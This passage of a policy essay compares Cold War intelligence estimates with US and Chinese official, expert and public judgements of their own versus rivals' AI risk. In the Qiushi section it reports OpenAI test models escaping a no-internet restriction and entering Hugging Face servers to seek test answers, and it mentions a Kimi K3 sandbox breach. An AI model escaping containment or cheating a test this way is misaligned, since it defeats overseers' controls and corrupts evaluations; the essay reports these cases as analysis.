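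The Air Force came closest to the combined error. It gave the highest estimates of Soviet missiles, and in a 1960 dissent its intelligence chief argued that Soviet forces were as likely to be meant for "outright military conquest" as for any other purpose. He assumed that the Soviets had the kind of force American planners valued most, and far worse plans for using it.

Army and Navy intelligence officers were also American but gave much lower, more accurate figures than the Air Force, so national loyalty can't explain the whole error. The Air Force operated America's bombers and long-range missiles, so a large Soviet threat helped its case for buying more of them. An office that judges a rival's AI while seeking money for its own could have a similar incentive.

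American estimates of the number of Soviet intercontinental missiles were then too low for most of the 1960s. Analysts assumed that the Soviets wanted only "a satisfactory deterrent", and that several hundred missiles would be enough. Garthoff finds this hard to understand, since the United States also wanted a deterrent and was deploying more than 1,000 missiles. Here, analysts would have done better to assume that the Soviets would copy American behaviour.

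Later estimates were mostly too high. Every annual estimate from 1974 to 1986 overstated how fast the Soviets were modernising their strategic forces. From 1978 to 1985, even the low end of the range for missile warheads was above the true number. A constant bias against the rival would have produced overestimates throughout, so the low estimates of the 1960s need another explanation. Analysts may sometimes overcorrect for their last mistake. Garthoff suggests they did this with the accuracy of Soviet missiles, which they underrated in the early 1970s and overrated from 1977.

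### Able Archer and the fear of a first strike

In November 1983, NATO ran Able Archer 83, that year's annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Its new features included simulated moves through each stage of alert. Some US aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. At the time, Soviet intelligence had a programme called RYaN to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear attack.

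*The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) describes an unusually strong Soviet reaction. Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions, and the Soviets and their allies suspended all other military flights from 4 to 10 November. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage sites to the units that would deliver them.

A US intelligence estimate in 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict". The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reviewed the secret files and disagreed in 1990, saying it had "little doubt" that NATO's 1983 Able Archer exercise had genuinely worried the Soviets. It accused US agencies of an "especially grave error" in assuming that, because they knew the United States was not going to start a war, Soviet leaders would believe this too.

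If the board was right, American analysts had underrated the danger their own side was creating rather than exaggerated the threat from their rival, because they knew the exercise was harmless and forgot that the Soviets did not know this. Not every American made that mistake. A week after the exercise, President Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that the United States should tell them it had no such intention. Underrating the risk from one's own AI is the same kind of mistake as the analysts'.

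Historians still disagree about how frightened the Soviet leaders were. The National Security Archive (2018) published a speech in which Yuri Andropov, who headed the KGB before he led the country, spoke of "the real risk of the outbreak of war". The archive concludes from this and other documents that senior people in Soviet intelligence, the military and the Politburo feared a first strike "to varying degrees".

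*The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) argues that Soviet leaders never believed the NATO exercise Able Archer 83 was a cover for an attack, and that the Soviet warning program RYaN was still little more than a research project. It cites a 1981 conversation in which Andropov told East Germany's security chief that the Americans were preparing for war but were "not willing to start a war". A CIA report that the National Security Archive (2025) published leaves open how much of the scare was real fear and how much Soviet officials had created or exploited for their own purposes.

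There is stronger evidence of alarm in the Soviet armed forces than in the Kremlin. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, then the senior US Air Force intelligence officer in Europe, later wrote that the Soviet 4th Air Army's alert included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. Miles could therefore be right about the politicians even if the board was right about the commanders. Even if the 1984 estimate was broadly correct about Soviet leaders, the board had a good case that the analysts behind it were overconfident, since US agencies had at first made little effort to consider other explanations for the Soviet reaction.

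### Why few teams estimate both sides

Foreign intelligence agencies exist to study other countries, so the people who estimate a rival's risk are rarely the people who estimate their own country's. The American officers running Able Archer knew it was only an exercise, but Jones and colleagues report that nobody had briefed them on what recent changes in Soviet thinking might mean. Perroots chose not to raise the alert level of Western forces in response to the Soviet moves. The board praised his decision but called it "fortuitous, if ill-informed".

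This division of labour can produce own-side bias even if no individual is biased. A US intelligence agency would have to judge a Chinese lab's AI model from outside, while an American developer can test its own. Suppose that each model has a 5% chance of causing serious harm, and that anything from 2% to 15% is plausible on the evidence. The agency prudently reports the worst case, 15%, and the developer reports its best estimate, 5%. An official comparing the two reports will see a gap of 10 percentage points between equally risky systems. The gap comes entirely from the two teams' different methods, though it would look like prejudice if one person had made both judgements.

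### Net assessment

In net assessment, one team studies both sides and how they affect each other. The Pentagon set up an Office of Net Assessment in 1973 under Andrew Marshall, who ran it for about four decades. Its staff compared American and foreign forces, military doctrines and long-term trends.

A simple comparison can reveal a double standard. In the 1970s, a panel of outside critics known as Team B, among others, called the Soviet build-up of missiles and bombers "unprecedented". Garthoff points out that the Soviet Union added 1,050 missile launchers and bombers between 1968 and 1972, while the United States had added 1,060 in the previous five years.

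Which rival looks stronger depends on what analysts count. The Soviet Union overtook the United States in intercontinental missiles in 1969, which looked like a growing Soviet lead. But the United States was fitting several warheads to each missile, and in 1980 it had 9,200 warheads ready for use to the Soviets' 6,000. A comparison of American and Chinese AI could likewise favour one country on computing power and the other on safeguards.

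A comparison also cannot settle what a rival intends. In the late 1970s, Air Force intelligence argued that Soviet civil defence had put the United States at a serious disadvantage. The CIA estimated that a nuclear war would immediately kill about 85 million Soviet citizens with little or no preparation, and 15 million if the Soviets had evacuated their cities and filled their shelters. The CIA concluded that civil defence would not embolden Soviet leaders to take a high risk of nuclear war, but the military intelligence services still held that it would strengthen the leaders' resolve in a crisis.

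Candour about one's own side may be the hardest requirement. The board's study of Able Archer was in effect a net assessment, because its writers could read the American files on both NATO's actions and the Soviet response. It came about six years after the exercise and stayed secret until 2015. Earlier, the State Department had given NATO allies a version of the 1984 estimate that left out Able Archer. A net assessment of loss-of-control risk would need American labs' failed safety tests as well as whatever was available on Chinese labs, and the people writing it would still work for one of the two governments.

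### The problem of hindsight

Hindsight bias, the tendency to think a known outcome was easier to predict than it was, is a serious objection to drawing lessons from famous failures. In the essay that Bruce reprinted, Davis says critics overrate how well they would have done and underrate how ambiguous the evidence was. After the test, Jeremiah had ten analysts spend about five days on the Indian files, and they could piece together signs that it was coming. But similar activity had been going on at the site for years, and before the test only one analyst was regularly assigned to the task.

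Hindsight also changes how people remember forecasts. In September 1962 a US estimate discussed at length whether the Soviets would put missiles in Cuba. According to Smith, it never said outright that they would not, or even that they "probably" would not. Robert Kennedy later wrote that it had ruled out the missiles "without reservation". Smith concedes that the estimate gave readers the impression that the Soviets would hold back, but its wording was much less certain than Kennedy recalled.

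Famous failures are also a poor sample of intelligence judgements. Smith reckoned that US national estimates had made at least 25,000 separate judgements in less than twenty years, and that senior readers judged the whole output by two or three of them. *Keeping an Open Mind*, by Heuer, cites Abraham Ben-Zvi's study of five surprise attacks, in which analysts' broad assumptions always prevailed over specific reports of preparations. Because the study covered only failures, it can't show how often the same habit leads to the right answer.

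An analyst's assumption about how a rival will behave may be right quite often. Many observers credit American protests with persuading India to call off its planned nuclear tests in 1995. An analyst who assumed that India would give way to foreign pressure would probably have been right that year. The same assumption was wrong in 1998, when India carried out nuclear tests.

The bomber and missile estimates are less open to this objection, because analysts wrote down numbers in advance and Garthoff follows them over decades, including some that were right. In 1963, analysts expected the Soviet medium- and intermediate-range missile force to level off at 700 to 750 launchers, and it reached 709. In *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, another chapter of his book, Heuer recommends checking whole series of past judgements, and notes that this is easier for numerical estimates than for political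 ones. Agencies could check forecasts of a rival's chip production or model release dates in the same way. They would learn much less by checking a forecast that a lab had a 5% chance of losing control of its system this year, because a year without such a loss would be likely whether the true risk was 1% or 20%.

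## How governments judge their own AI and a rival's

Governments rarely put numbers on AI risk, so nobody can check their judgements the way Garthoff checked estimates of Soviet missiles. They make most of their claims in speeches, interviews and official journals. For each claim we can ask what the risk is, whose system poses it, and what evidence supports it. The answers can expose a double standard, but they don't measure own-side bias, because officials choose their words for an audience and nobody knows how differently American and Chinese systems should be rated.

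### What each side says about the same capabilities

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed cyberattacks and military AI in a television interview on 20 November 2026, the day after President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) describes his remarks. The fullest Chinese warning came from Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"), published earlier that week in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal.

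Two other Chinese pieces are more pointed, though neither is a government statement. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?") (Zhong Yan 钟言, 2026), written for the journal's website in July, discusses an escape by American models. *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* ("From Technological Change to Global Governance") (Zhou Li 周力, 2026), from September, compares national AI policies.

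| Speaker | Capability | Risk | Whose system | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bessent | Cyber operations | Attacks that use "dangerous" models | China's | None |
| Qing Yuan | Cyber operations | Criminals' automated attacks on city water and power systems | No country's | Attacks in 2026, without places or names |
| Bessent | Military AI | Major operations with no human involved | Both countries' | None |
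| Zhou | Military AI | Choosing targets in operations against Iran | America's | Foreign media reports |
| Qing Yuan | Military AI | Machine errors that escalate a conflict | No country's | None |
| Qing Yuan | Superintelligence | Models with their own goals that threaten human survival | No country's | None |
| Zhong | Autonomous agents | Escape from a closed test | America's | OpenAI's own account |

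Every speaker who blames a single country blames their own country's rival. Bessent and Zhou are talking about hostile use, where each country has good reason to fear the other more than itself. Zhong's accusation is about loss of control, and it is the best documented because OpenAI disclosed the incident.

Bessent concluded that the best defence against Chinese models is for American labs to keep their lead. To support that, he would need to show that hackers used Chinese models and that those models helped them more than American ones would have. A record of Chinese hacking doesn't establish either point. He may have had such evidence and kept it out of a television interview.

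Some of the contrast in tone comes from the kind of text. A Treasury secretary answering a journalist can be blunt, while an essayist in a party journal can criticise "individual countries" without naming them.

When American officials say "super intelligence", or SI, they may mean AI in general rather than a system that outsmarts people. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, explains that SI is Trump's preferred name for AI.

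Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), while Xi said the technology must develop under human control. Dismissing the danger from every country's AI may be a serious mistake, but it isn't own-side bias, because it doesn't favour American systems over Chinese ones.

A government can also favour its own side through its choice of safety standard. *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) reports that Chinese authorities see closed American models, such as Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as national security risks. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Chinese developers promote open-weight models, which anyone can download, partly because security teams can inspect and modify them.

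That is a real advantage, but experts warn that outsiders can modify and spread open models without permission. Since the leading Chinese models are mostly open and the leading American ones mostly closed, a rule that treats open models as safer favours China without mentioning it. An American rule that treats models as safest when a company can withdraw them would favour the United States in the same way.

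### The claim that China is racing to build AGI

In its 2024 annual report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made it its top recommendation that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. AGI usually means AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI".

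*China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, an article in the online newsletter Obsolete, looked for the evidence. The commission's report has 793 pages and 344 endnotes but mentions AGI only a few times, always when recommending that the United States race to build it. The report covers China's wish for an AI industry that can withstand American restrictions, which is a different aim from building AGI. Helberg did not reply to the newsletter's request for comment.

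The report also contains errors that suggest its writers didn't know the technology well. They called OpenAI "a closed model", although it is a company, and referred to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed. They defined AGI inconsistently, both as systems "as good as or better than" humans and as systems that would surpass the sharpest minds at every task.

Critics of the claim read Chinese policy as a plan to spread useful AI through the economy. They rely mainly on the State Council's 2017 development plan, which set the goal of making China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan describes that goal in terms of applications in the economy and society. Its target for the industry was 1 trillion yuan, which Obsolete puts at about $190 billion in 2024 dollars. For comparison, the Chinese AI market was commercially forecast in 2024 to reach $155 billion by 2030, and the American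 market $224 billion. The target therefore looks like ordinary industrial growth, far short of what some forecasters expect from AGI.

In a comment that Obsolete reprinted, the writer Gwern relayed an account from Steve Hsu, who had long predicted that Chinese technology would overtake the West's. Hsu met investors, researchers and officials in China and reported that they had no interest in an AI arms race. They felt that China could let Americans take the risks and catch up a few years later, and nobody wanted to spend a billion dollars training one model without clear backing from the top. This is a second-hand account of one man's meetings, though it is somewhat more credible because it went against his usual view.

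Defenders of the claim can reply that Chinese companies do pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the Chinese lab Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs thinks Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not yet in AI that far exceeds humans.

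The models are evidence for this reply. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Zhou writes that it has 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. It ranked fourth among 189 models that the testing firm Artificial Analysis compared. A company that wanted only to deploy existing AI would have little reason to train a model that large.

Intentions can change too, so a plan from 2017 isn't conclusive evidence of what Chinese leaders want in 2026. The US intelligence assessment that Beijing aims to lead in AI by 2030 is more recent, but a country can try to lead in AI without running a crash programme to build AGI.

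"China is racing" doesn't distinguish Chinese companies from the Chinese state. As of 2026, there is good evidence that several Chinese companies are trying to build very general AI, but the evidence for a state programme like the Manhattan Project remains weak. Even the later evidence about the companies doesn't make Helberg's statement a sound judgement at the time, because the commission had published nothing to support it.

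The recommendation also needed a second claim, which is closer to own-side bias. Even if China was racing, that would justify the United States racing only if an American AGI would be much less dangerous than a Chinese one, or if coming second would be very harmful. An American AGI may well be less likely to attack Americans. But according to Obsolete, the commission had no plan for controlling the system it wanted to build, so it had no good reason to assume that the risk of losing control was low.

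### Whether mirror-imaging explains the claim

American labs openly say they are trying to build AGI. Mirror-imaging could lead an American who knows little about Chinese leaders to assume that they want it too. The commission's report fits this explanation. The commission published no evidence of Chinese plans for AGI, and it proposed that the United States do what Helberg said China was doing.

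Other explanations fit as well. The commissioners may have had secret evidence, or they may have assumed the worst because they thought it prudent. They may also have misread references to world-leading AI in China's 2017 plan as a plan for AGI, which they could have done without projecting American aims onto China.

Mirror-imaging also doesn't fully explain the claim. Someone who assumed that Chinese leaders think like Americans should also have expected them to share American worries about safety. There was already evidence that they did. In July 2024 the Communist Party released a document that Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy, called the clearest sign yet that concern about AI safety had reached the party's top leaders. In his warning, Helberg credited China with American ambition but didn't mention caution. The US Air Force made a similar mistake about Soviet missiles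 when it assumed that Moscow wanted the same weapons as American planners, but for conquest.

It is sometimes right to assume that China will do what America does. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study of Chinese military writing, notes that the White House published two reports on AI strategy in 2016 and China issued its national plan in July 2017. Some outside analysts found considerable similarities between the plan and the reports, from the main goals to the policy details. If Chinese leaders watch American policy this closely, an American crash programme might lead them to start the one that Helberg described. The study warns of this kind of self-fulfilling prophecy.

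Mirror-imaging is a plausible explanation, but the published record isn't enough to confirm it. Researchers could test it by giving half of a group of American officials Chinese policy documents to read, then asking the whole group what China wants from AI. If officials had been filling a gap in their knowledge with their own country's aims, those who read the documents should be less sure than the rest that China shares those aims. If officials say China shares them mainly to win funding, the documents should make little difference.

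### How Chinese military writers see American AI

The same study also examines Chinese views in detail. Its author searched China's largest academic database for articles with both "intelligent" and "military" in the title, and read all 140 that appeared between 1988 and 2022. Most of the writers were military officers, defence engineers, policy analysts or academics, many of them at military institutes, universities and companies.

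Ninety of the articles mention the United States, and its name appears more often than those of all other countries combined. The writers treat America as both a rival and a model. They study its plans, borrow its terms and measure China against it. The first article, from 1988, urged China to feel "some sense of urgency" because of American progress on software to support military decisions.

Interest in military AI grew quickly after 2014, when the Pentagon announced its Third Offset Strategy, a plan to keep its military advantage through new technology. It grew further in 2016, when AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat a top player at the board game Go. Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defence University warned that a country that fell behind in military AI might never catch up, "because war may not give you time".

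Meanwhile, many American commentators said China was winning or had already won. In 2021 the Pentagon's former software chief said the contest was over. Chinese military writers thought China was behind the United States, and some thought it was also behind Israel and Russia in practical uses. Some of these experts must have been wrong, since each country had experts warning that the other was ahead.

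This looks a little like mirror-image perception, since each side describes the other as the source of instability and its own build-up as a response. But the Chinese writers admired American work, wanted to copy it, and feared that American systems would work well, so they don't fit a simple picture of people looking down on a rival's technology.

For that reason the study is only indirect evidence about own-side bias. Overrating a rival's strength can make hostile use seem more dangerous, but it is not a judgment about whether the rival's systems are likely to go wrong. The articles contain little worry about Chinese systems going wrong either. Li Hao and Du Yanbo were an exception, arguing that adopting AI hastily could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder" to China's armed forces. Nearly all the other writers urged China to move faster.

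The selection of articles probably exaggerates that enthusiasm, because people who write about military AI tend to believe in it. They also wrote in public, and they don't speak for the Chinese military. Still, their urgency is hard to reconcile with Zhou's claim that America treats AI as a tool of national security while China puts people first. China's own 2017 plan called for AI in military command and defence equipment.

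### The *Qiushi* essay on loss of control

Qing Yuan's essay goes much further than most official writing on the dangers of AI. Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and could even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

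Readers disagree about how much the warning means. The Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion" can also mean "intelligence burst", a looser term that doesn't imply AI rapidly improving itself. Some may read the essay as the journal's view rather than a change of policy. But Qiushi's website (求是网) repeated the warning word for word on 27 November, in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), so the journal's editors didn't treat it as a slip.

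The essay names no model, test or incident to support the warning, even though Zhong had described an incident at length on the journal's website four months earlier. OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model could attack computer systems. Its researchers had relaxed some safety limits but barred the models from direct internet access. The models reached the internet anyway, inferred that the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and entered its servers. Zhong compared them to a student who climbs out of an exam room to search the teacher's desk for the answers.

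Qing Yuan calls for monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control, but doesn't ask anyone to slow down. The essay also calls for countries to begin cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief and public health. It criticizes "individual countries", clearly meaning the United States, for successive rounds of export controls and for making rules in small clubs outside the United Nations. The essay therefore treats loss of control as a problem everyone shares, but blames the failure to cooperate mainly on the United States.

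### Whether Chinese warnings cover Chinese systems

A Chinese reader might not take the essay's warning about "frontier models" to include China's own, although it literally does, since Kimi K3 ranks near the top. Elsewhere the essay cites a World Bank figure that a few developed countries hold 87% of large models, which could suggest that the dangerous ones are mostly foreign. It also mentions flaws in widely used open-source models that harmed companies in dozens of countries. Chinese labs are leading suppliers of open models, but the essay doesn't identify who made the faulty ones.

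Zhong blames the escape more directly on US policy, writing that the United States pays little attention to safety because it leaves AI to the market, and that the OpenAI incident is an example of the result. Zhong does not compare US labs with Chinese ones. One escape is weak evidence about a whole country's policy, particularly when the company itself reported it. If observers judge countries by the failures their labs disclose, the country whose labs disclose the most will look the most dangerous.

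Chinese models have their own problems. In the column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) discusses a breach of a sandbox, or sealed test environment, involving Kimi K3. If Zhong's reasoning about OpenAI is right, that breach should count against Chinese policy too. Thorbecke also reports that Chinese researchers and policymakers acknowledge the risks.

China's domestic rules are better evidence than its essays that the government worries about Chinese systems. The government introduced a safety framework in 2024 that covered loss of control, expanded it in 2025, and has begun to write specific rules for AI agents that are meant to leave decisions with the user. The latest framework warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend, according to Thorbecke. Chinese developers are the first readers of these documents, so officials would have had little reason to write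 them if they believed that only American models could escape.

A government that regulates AI at home can still show own-side bias, because it can worry about its own labs while exaggerating how much worse a rival's are. Regulation rules out only the crude version of the bias, in which officials think their own systems carry no risk.

The American government also puts pressure on its companies, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Zhou writes that Bessent has discussed placing about 5% of leading labs' shares in a vehicle that the government would choose. These examples show that Washington doesn't simply trust its own labs. But they are poor evidence that officials worry about American systems escaping control, because they mostly concern who controls the technology, and the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's restrictions.

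### The dialogue and the incident channel

In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and open a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match almost word for word. The main difference is that the White House wrote "SI" where the Chinese State Council wrote "AI". Berkowitz reports that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to say "super intelligence". China's state news agency, Xinhua, also used "AI" in its report, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

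The agreement is evidence against the idea that each government sees danger only in the other's AI. In October, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that both countries had the ability and the responsibility to govern AI well together, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). After the Shenzhen meeting in November, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". Specialists have also looked for common ground. In Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, an American and a Chinese author propose limits on AI in national security.

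A channel for incidents is still weak evidence of what each side believes about itself. A government might want one because it thinks its own models could cause an accident, or only because it wants early warning of the other side's accidents. Berkowitz notes that nobody has said which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. The talks haven't ended the rivalry. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres.

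### Sincere belief, rhetoric and lobbying

Officials may believe what they say, or they may say it because it helps them. These motives are hard to separate, since people can come to believe claims that suit them. A partial test is whether a statement goes against the speaker's interests. Bessent's remark about Chinese models supported chip controls that his own government was tightening, so he had reason to make it whether or not he believed it. The *Qiushi* warning went a little more against China's interests, because China promotes AI as a source of growth, but it also strengthened the case for global rules and against American export controls.

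Chinese officials were inconsistent about such warnings in September, though each may have been sincere. The government objected to a threat narrative only when it was about China. When a reporter asked about an American AI company's claim that Chinese AI threatened the United States, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that spreading stories of an AI threat served nobody, according to China.com (中华网) in *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益* (2026). That same month, China's intelligence chief named American models as signs of a growing cyber danger.

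People outside government can be more extreme. *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026) reports that at a conference in Malaysia, Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, accused Washington of "weaponising and militarising AI". He also said that China would never let any country dominate AI, and that Beijing remained committed to strengthening its own position. An American hawk could say almost the same about China. Gao holds no government post in that account, so his speech is better evidence of the language people use than of what officials believe.

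Some speakers also have a financial motive. In 2024 OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, told a Washington think tank that the United States faced a "compute gap", a phrase that Obsolete compares with the false missile gap. In China, Wang Li of the China Electronics Technology Group, a defence contractor, wrote in 2017 that the country "urgently needs to catch up" in military AI. Both worked for organisations that stood to gain if their governments agreed. On a similar problem, Krasodomski (2026) sensibly argues in *Is AI really getting out of control?* that governments should take Anthropic's warning about AI seriously, but not let it become an excuse for entrenching American labs or escalating the rivalry with Beijing.

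A motive to exaggerate doesn't make a claim false, and historians still disagree about how sincere Soviet leaders' fears were in 1983, even though many of the secret files are now open. The incident channel may provide better evidence sooner. If either government used it to report an escape by one of its own models before the other side found out, it would be acting against its own interest, which would be a much better sign of sincere concern than another warning about the rival.

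## What surveys of the public and of experts show

Anonymous survey respondents usually have less reason than ministers or lobbyists to say what suits their government, so surveys are a useful check on official statements. But pollsters mostly ask whom people trust with AI rather than how dangerous a particular country's AI is. Very few researchers have asked people to judge the same system when different countries or companies control it.

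### Trust in governments to regulate AI

In spring 2025, Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries, not including China, whether they trusted their own country, the EU, the U.S. or China to regulate AI effectively. *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports the answers about people's own countries, and Pew's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* reports the rest.

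| Regulator | Trust (median of 25 countries) | Distrust (median) | Americans who trust it | Americans who distrust it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own country | 55% | 32% | 44% | 47% |
| European Union | 53% | 34% | 43% | 40% |
| United States | 37% | 48% | 44% | 47% |
| China | 27% | 60% | 13% | 76% |

People don't always prefer their own country. In India 89% trusted theirs to regulate AI, but in Greece only 22% did, while around four in ten Greeks trusted the EU. Americans were divided about their own country and trusted the EU about as much. Among Republicans, 54% trusted the United States, compared with 36% of Democrats. In most of the countries, supporters of the governing party trusted their country more than other people did, so respondents may be siding with their party as much as with their country.

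Trust in the two leading AI powers also varied by country. At least six in ten people in Nigeria, Israel, India and Kenya trusted the United States. In Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia, more people trusted China than distrusted it, but in Japan only 7% trusted it.

Americans trusted their own country to regulate AI more than they trusted China by 31 percentage points, whereas the medians for all 25 countries differ by only 10. The 21-point difference is not a clean measure of own-side bias, because opinion in the rest of the world is divided and can't serve as a neutral benchmark. In Turkey, 57% of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. Many respondents were probably reporting their general opinion of a country.

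The survey also isn't a swap test, because only the wording is held fixed. American and Chinese regulators have different laws, powers and records, so some difference in trust is warranted, though nobody knows how much. The question is also about effective regulation, so someone could think Beijing controls its companies very effectively and still fear what it would do with their models.

People also have a good reason to prefer a regulator they can complain to. A Chinese user quoted in Melbourne Asia Review said that, as a citizen, they could seek protection if something went wrong at home, but wouldn't know "which number to call" if the data leaked to the United States. An American could have the same problem if their data leaked to China.

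The clearest sign of a pattern on both sides comes from parallel surveys in the United States and China, reported in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2026). On AI governance, each public trusted its own government most and the rival government least, with the EU, technology companies and research institutes in between. A shared low opinion of China can't explain both results. But each public might reasonably expect its own government to look after it better, so the answers could reflect different interests rather than bias. People who thought AI was good for society and supported international cooperation trusted many institutions more, including the rival government.

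Even trust in AI itself is a poor measure of how risky people think it is. *Beyond Risk Reduction* (2026), based on a nationally representative survey of 10,294 Chinese adults, argues that trusting AI does not necessarily make people less aware of its risks. A Chinese respondent might trust DeepSeek more than ChatGPT and still think both could do serious harm.

### Trust in the models themselves

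Other pollsters have asked about AI models instead of regulators. In 2026 the London consultancy Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. According to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*, people trusted models from their own country most, then Japanese models, with American ones just behind. Chinese models drew both strong trust and strong distrust. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce notes in *China's AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* that Public First did not poll in China. The results therefore can't show whether Chinese people also favour their own country's models.

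Yet in 11 of the 15 countries, including Canada, Britain and France, people tended to think China was ahead of the United States in AI. Respondents seem to have judged competence and trustworthiness separately.

In 2018, researchers randomly assigned Americans to rate the quality of either American or Chinese AI research. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that 46% of those asked about American research rated it above average or the best in the world, compared with 52% of those asked about Chinese research. If Americans had favoured their own side on capability, the first figure should have been higher, because the United States was at least China's equal by most measures. Rating a rival as highly capable can make it seem more threatening, so these ratings are not evidence that Americans judged risk fairly.

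A few studies get closer to a swap test by separating the model from whoever runs it. In *US and European users open to Chinese AI models like DeepSeek*, Jiang describes a survey of more than 1,000 users by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It found that 71% of the American respondents were willing to adopt Chinese models, but more than half of the Americans would use them only on computers outside China. Hosting a model elsewhere changes who can see the data but not the model itself, so much of those users' worry was about who runs it. Their condition addresses only part of the risk, because a model can have hidden flaws wherever it runs.

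In the chatbot experiment by Liu and colleagues, the Chinese label lowered Americans' "human-like trust" by 0.26 of a standard deviation. This is a fairly small effect, about half the average in the experiments on American party politics that Ditto and colleagues pooled. The researchers expected a larger gap among people with high "collective narcissism", an inflated belief in their nation's greatness combined with sensitivity to criticism, but did not find one. After the debate, the two groups gave the chatbot similar ratings for objectivity. The researchers did not measure trust again, so nobody knows whether the original suspicion faded.

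In *One Schema, Two Verdicts?* (Cheng, 2026), participants evaluated an identical model that they were told came from their own nation, a rival power or an international open-source community. The third label makes this better than a comparison of only "ours" and "theirs", which can't show whether people are rating their own side too high or the rival too low. Cheng concludes that people judge AI by its geopolitical identity as well as its capabilities. However, the paper is about public sentiment, and someone can dislike a foreign product without thinking it more likely to cause an accident.

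### Autonomous weapons and the case for deterrence

In spring 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit, surveyed 3,128 American adults about AI and national security. Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that 48% opposed the United States developing autonomous AI weapons and 39% supported it. When the pollsters asked people to suppose that other nations had developed such weapons first, 53% were in favour and 32% against. Strong support rose from 12% to 25%, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*.

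This need not be a double standard. Suppose a woman thinks autonomous weapons are equally dangerous in anyone's hands. She would most like nobody to have them, but if that is impossible, she would rather both countries had them than only the rival. She will tell Gallup that she opposes American weapons, and then that she supports them if another country builds them first. She can give both answers without changing her mind about how safe the weapons are or thinking the American ones are safer.

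Her reasoning becomes a double standard if she applies it only to her own country. Pollsters could test this by asking whether China would be justified in building autonomous weapons after the United States had done so. If she says no, she needs a further reason, such as China's past conduct, for treating the two countries differently. The results that Vigers and Lall report include neither such a question nor a comparison of how likely American and foreign weapons are to malfunction.

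The survey results show why deterrence appeals to people. About 87% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years. The Axios headline mentions China, but the hypothetical was about other nations in general, so we can't tell whether Americans would react more strongly to Chinese weapons than to French ones.

People who want to keep up with a rival can also want to cooperate with it. In 2018, the Centre for the Governance of AI asked Americans whether the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China on the dangers. On average, people weakly agreed with both, and their answers to the two questions were almost unrelated. Some had first read a message from a senior security official about staying ahead of China, but it made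 little difference to their answers. A warning that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war did reduce support for military investment.

### Military AI in other countries

Most experiments on autonomous weapons have used American participants, often with terrorists as the target, which may make the weapons look more acceptable. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, reports a preregistered experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. The experiment varied what participants learned about the risk of hitting the wrong target, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

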